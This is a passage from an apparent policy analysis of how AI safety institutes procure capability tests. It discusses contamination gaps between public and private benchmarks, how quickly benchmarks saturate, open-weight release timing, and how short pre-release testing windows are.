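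This is largely true for automated tests, as long as they still measure something. Private tests can be especially valuable. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, only six points below GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which CAISI built and kept private, it scored 42%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI describes PortBench as uncontaminated, meaning models shouldn't have seen the answers in training. The two tests measure somewhat different skills, but the gap on PortBench was still much larger than the public test suggested. An institute that had to start buying PortBench in June 2026 wouldn't have had this result in July.

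The objection is weaker when a model can do something nobody has written a good test for yet. The institute then has to buy the test after it sees the need, so the lead time delays testing. Open-weight models give a rough deadline for that purchase, because a company can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

In its analysis of cyber tests, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. On the institute's narrower tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February 2026, 131 days before GLM-5.2. If UK AISI had noticed a worrying new ability in Opus 4.6 on the day it came out and immediately advertised an open tender for a test, then at the pace of the chemistry and biology tender, DSIT would have signed the contract on 5 August. By then, a model with similar skills would have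 been available for anyone to download for 50 days.

Ready-made tests also don't replace expert grading or uplift studies, which have to wait for the model itself.

### How quickly do tests become too easy?

According to Epoch AI, models tend to reach the maximum score on a benchmark within one to three years, so a test bought in advance is useful for only a limited time.

In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, all five models scored between 95% and 100% on the three mathematics tests. GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one of them, 97.8% to 95.0%, although Mythos Preview was far ahead in hacking and software engineering. CAISI also lists six older tests as "historical", including Humanity's Last Exam and the hacking test Cybench. It had described all six in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models. CAISI still uses old results from these tests to compare models over time, but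 within about nine months it had stopped relying on them for its main results.

The hacking test ExploitBench became outdated even faster. It gives a model 41 known weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model can exploit them. Mythos Preview had the best score in CAISI's assessment, 57%. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 57 days after CAISI finished its report, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score as 100%.

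The two scores may not be strictly comparable, because OpenAI ran its own test and CAISI had adapted ExploitBench to its own software. But once any model scores 100% on a test, the test is of little use for comparing the most capable models.

Replacing a test's questions can make it useful again. The technology company noze reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra scored only 39% on a version of ExploitBench built from weaknesses found in the previous three months. The new tasks may have been harder, or Astra may have done so well on the old ones partly because it had learned about them in training. Either way, the tester needs a steady supply of new tasks more than a single large set.

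Epoch AI faces the same problem with its index. It began tracking nine more benchmarks in one month and another 13 soon after, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Lead time determines how early an institute has to order a replacement test. Suppose a test stays useful for one year and a supplier needs 90 days after signing to deliver a new one. If an open tender takes 181 days, the institute has to publish the notice 94 days after it starts using the current test, before it has much idea how quickly models are improving on it.

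A faster purchase lets the institute order the replacement later. Suppose it uses a DPS, allows two weeks for bids, and has the supplier start 31 days after the bid deadline, as RAND Europe did. If delivery still takes 90 days, the institute can wait 230 days before ordering. By then it will have seen several more models take the test and can ask for questions of the right difficulty.

If the test lasts three years, the difference between the two purchases hardly matters, because even the open tender can be put off for more than two years. So contracting time does the most harm in fields where models improve fastest, which in 2026 clearly included hacking.

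### How long do testers get before a release?

Tests that might influence a release have the tightest deadline, because the institute has to finish them after the developer provides the model and before it goes on sale. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so the law doesn't guarantee CAISI a minimum number of days.

The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. If Anthropic gave them access only after NIST announced its agreement with the company, they had at most 54 days to test the model before its release.

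None of the open competitions with known dates would fit into that period. A DPS order might, with two weeks for bids and another 31 days until work begins, but the supplier would have only nine days left to test the model and report. A direct award like Avella's, signed within 20 days, would leave about a month. In either case, the institute would have to know on the first day exactly what it wanted, and the developer would have to let the supplier use the model.

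Testers probably don't have much more time with each model than they did in 2024. A developer that releases a new flagship every two or three months can hardly give them half a year with each one. The White House's testing framework, in which the centre plays a role according to Reuters, could set a minimum testing period, but its terms were still secret in September 2026.

Evaluators may get almost no advance access to open-weight models from companies that don't cooperate with CAISI. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers on 13 June 2026 and released it for everyone to download three days later.
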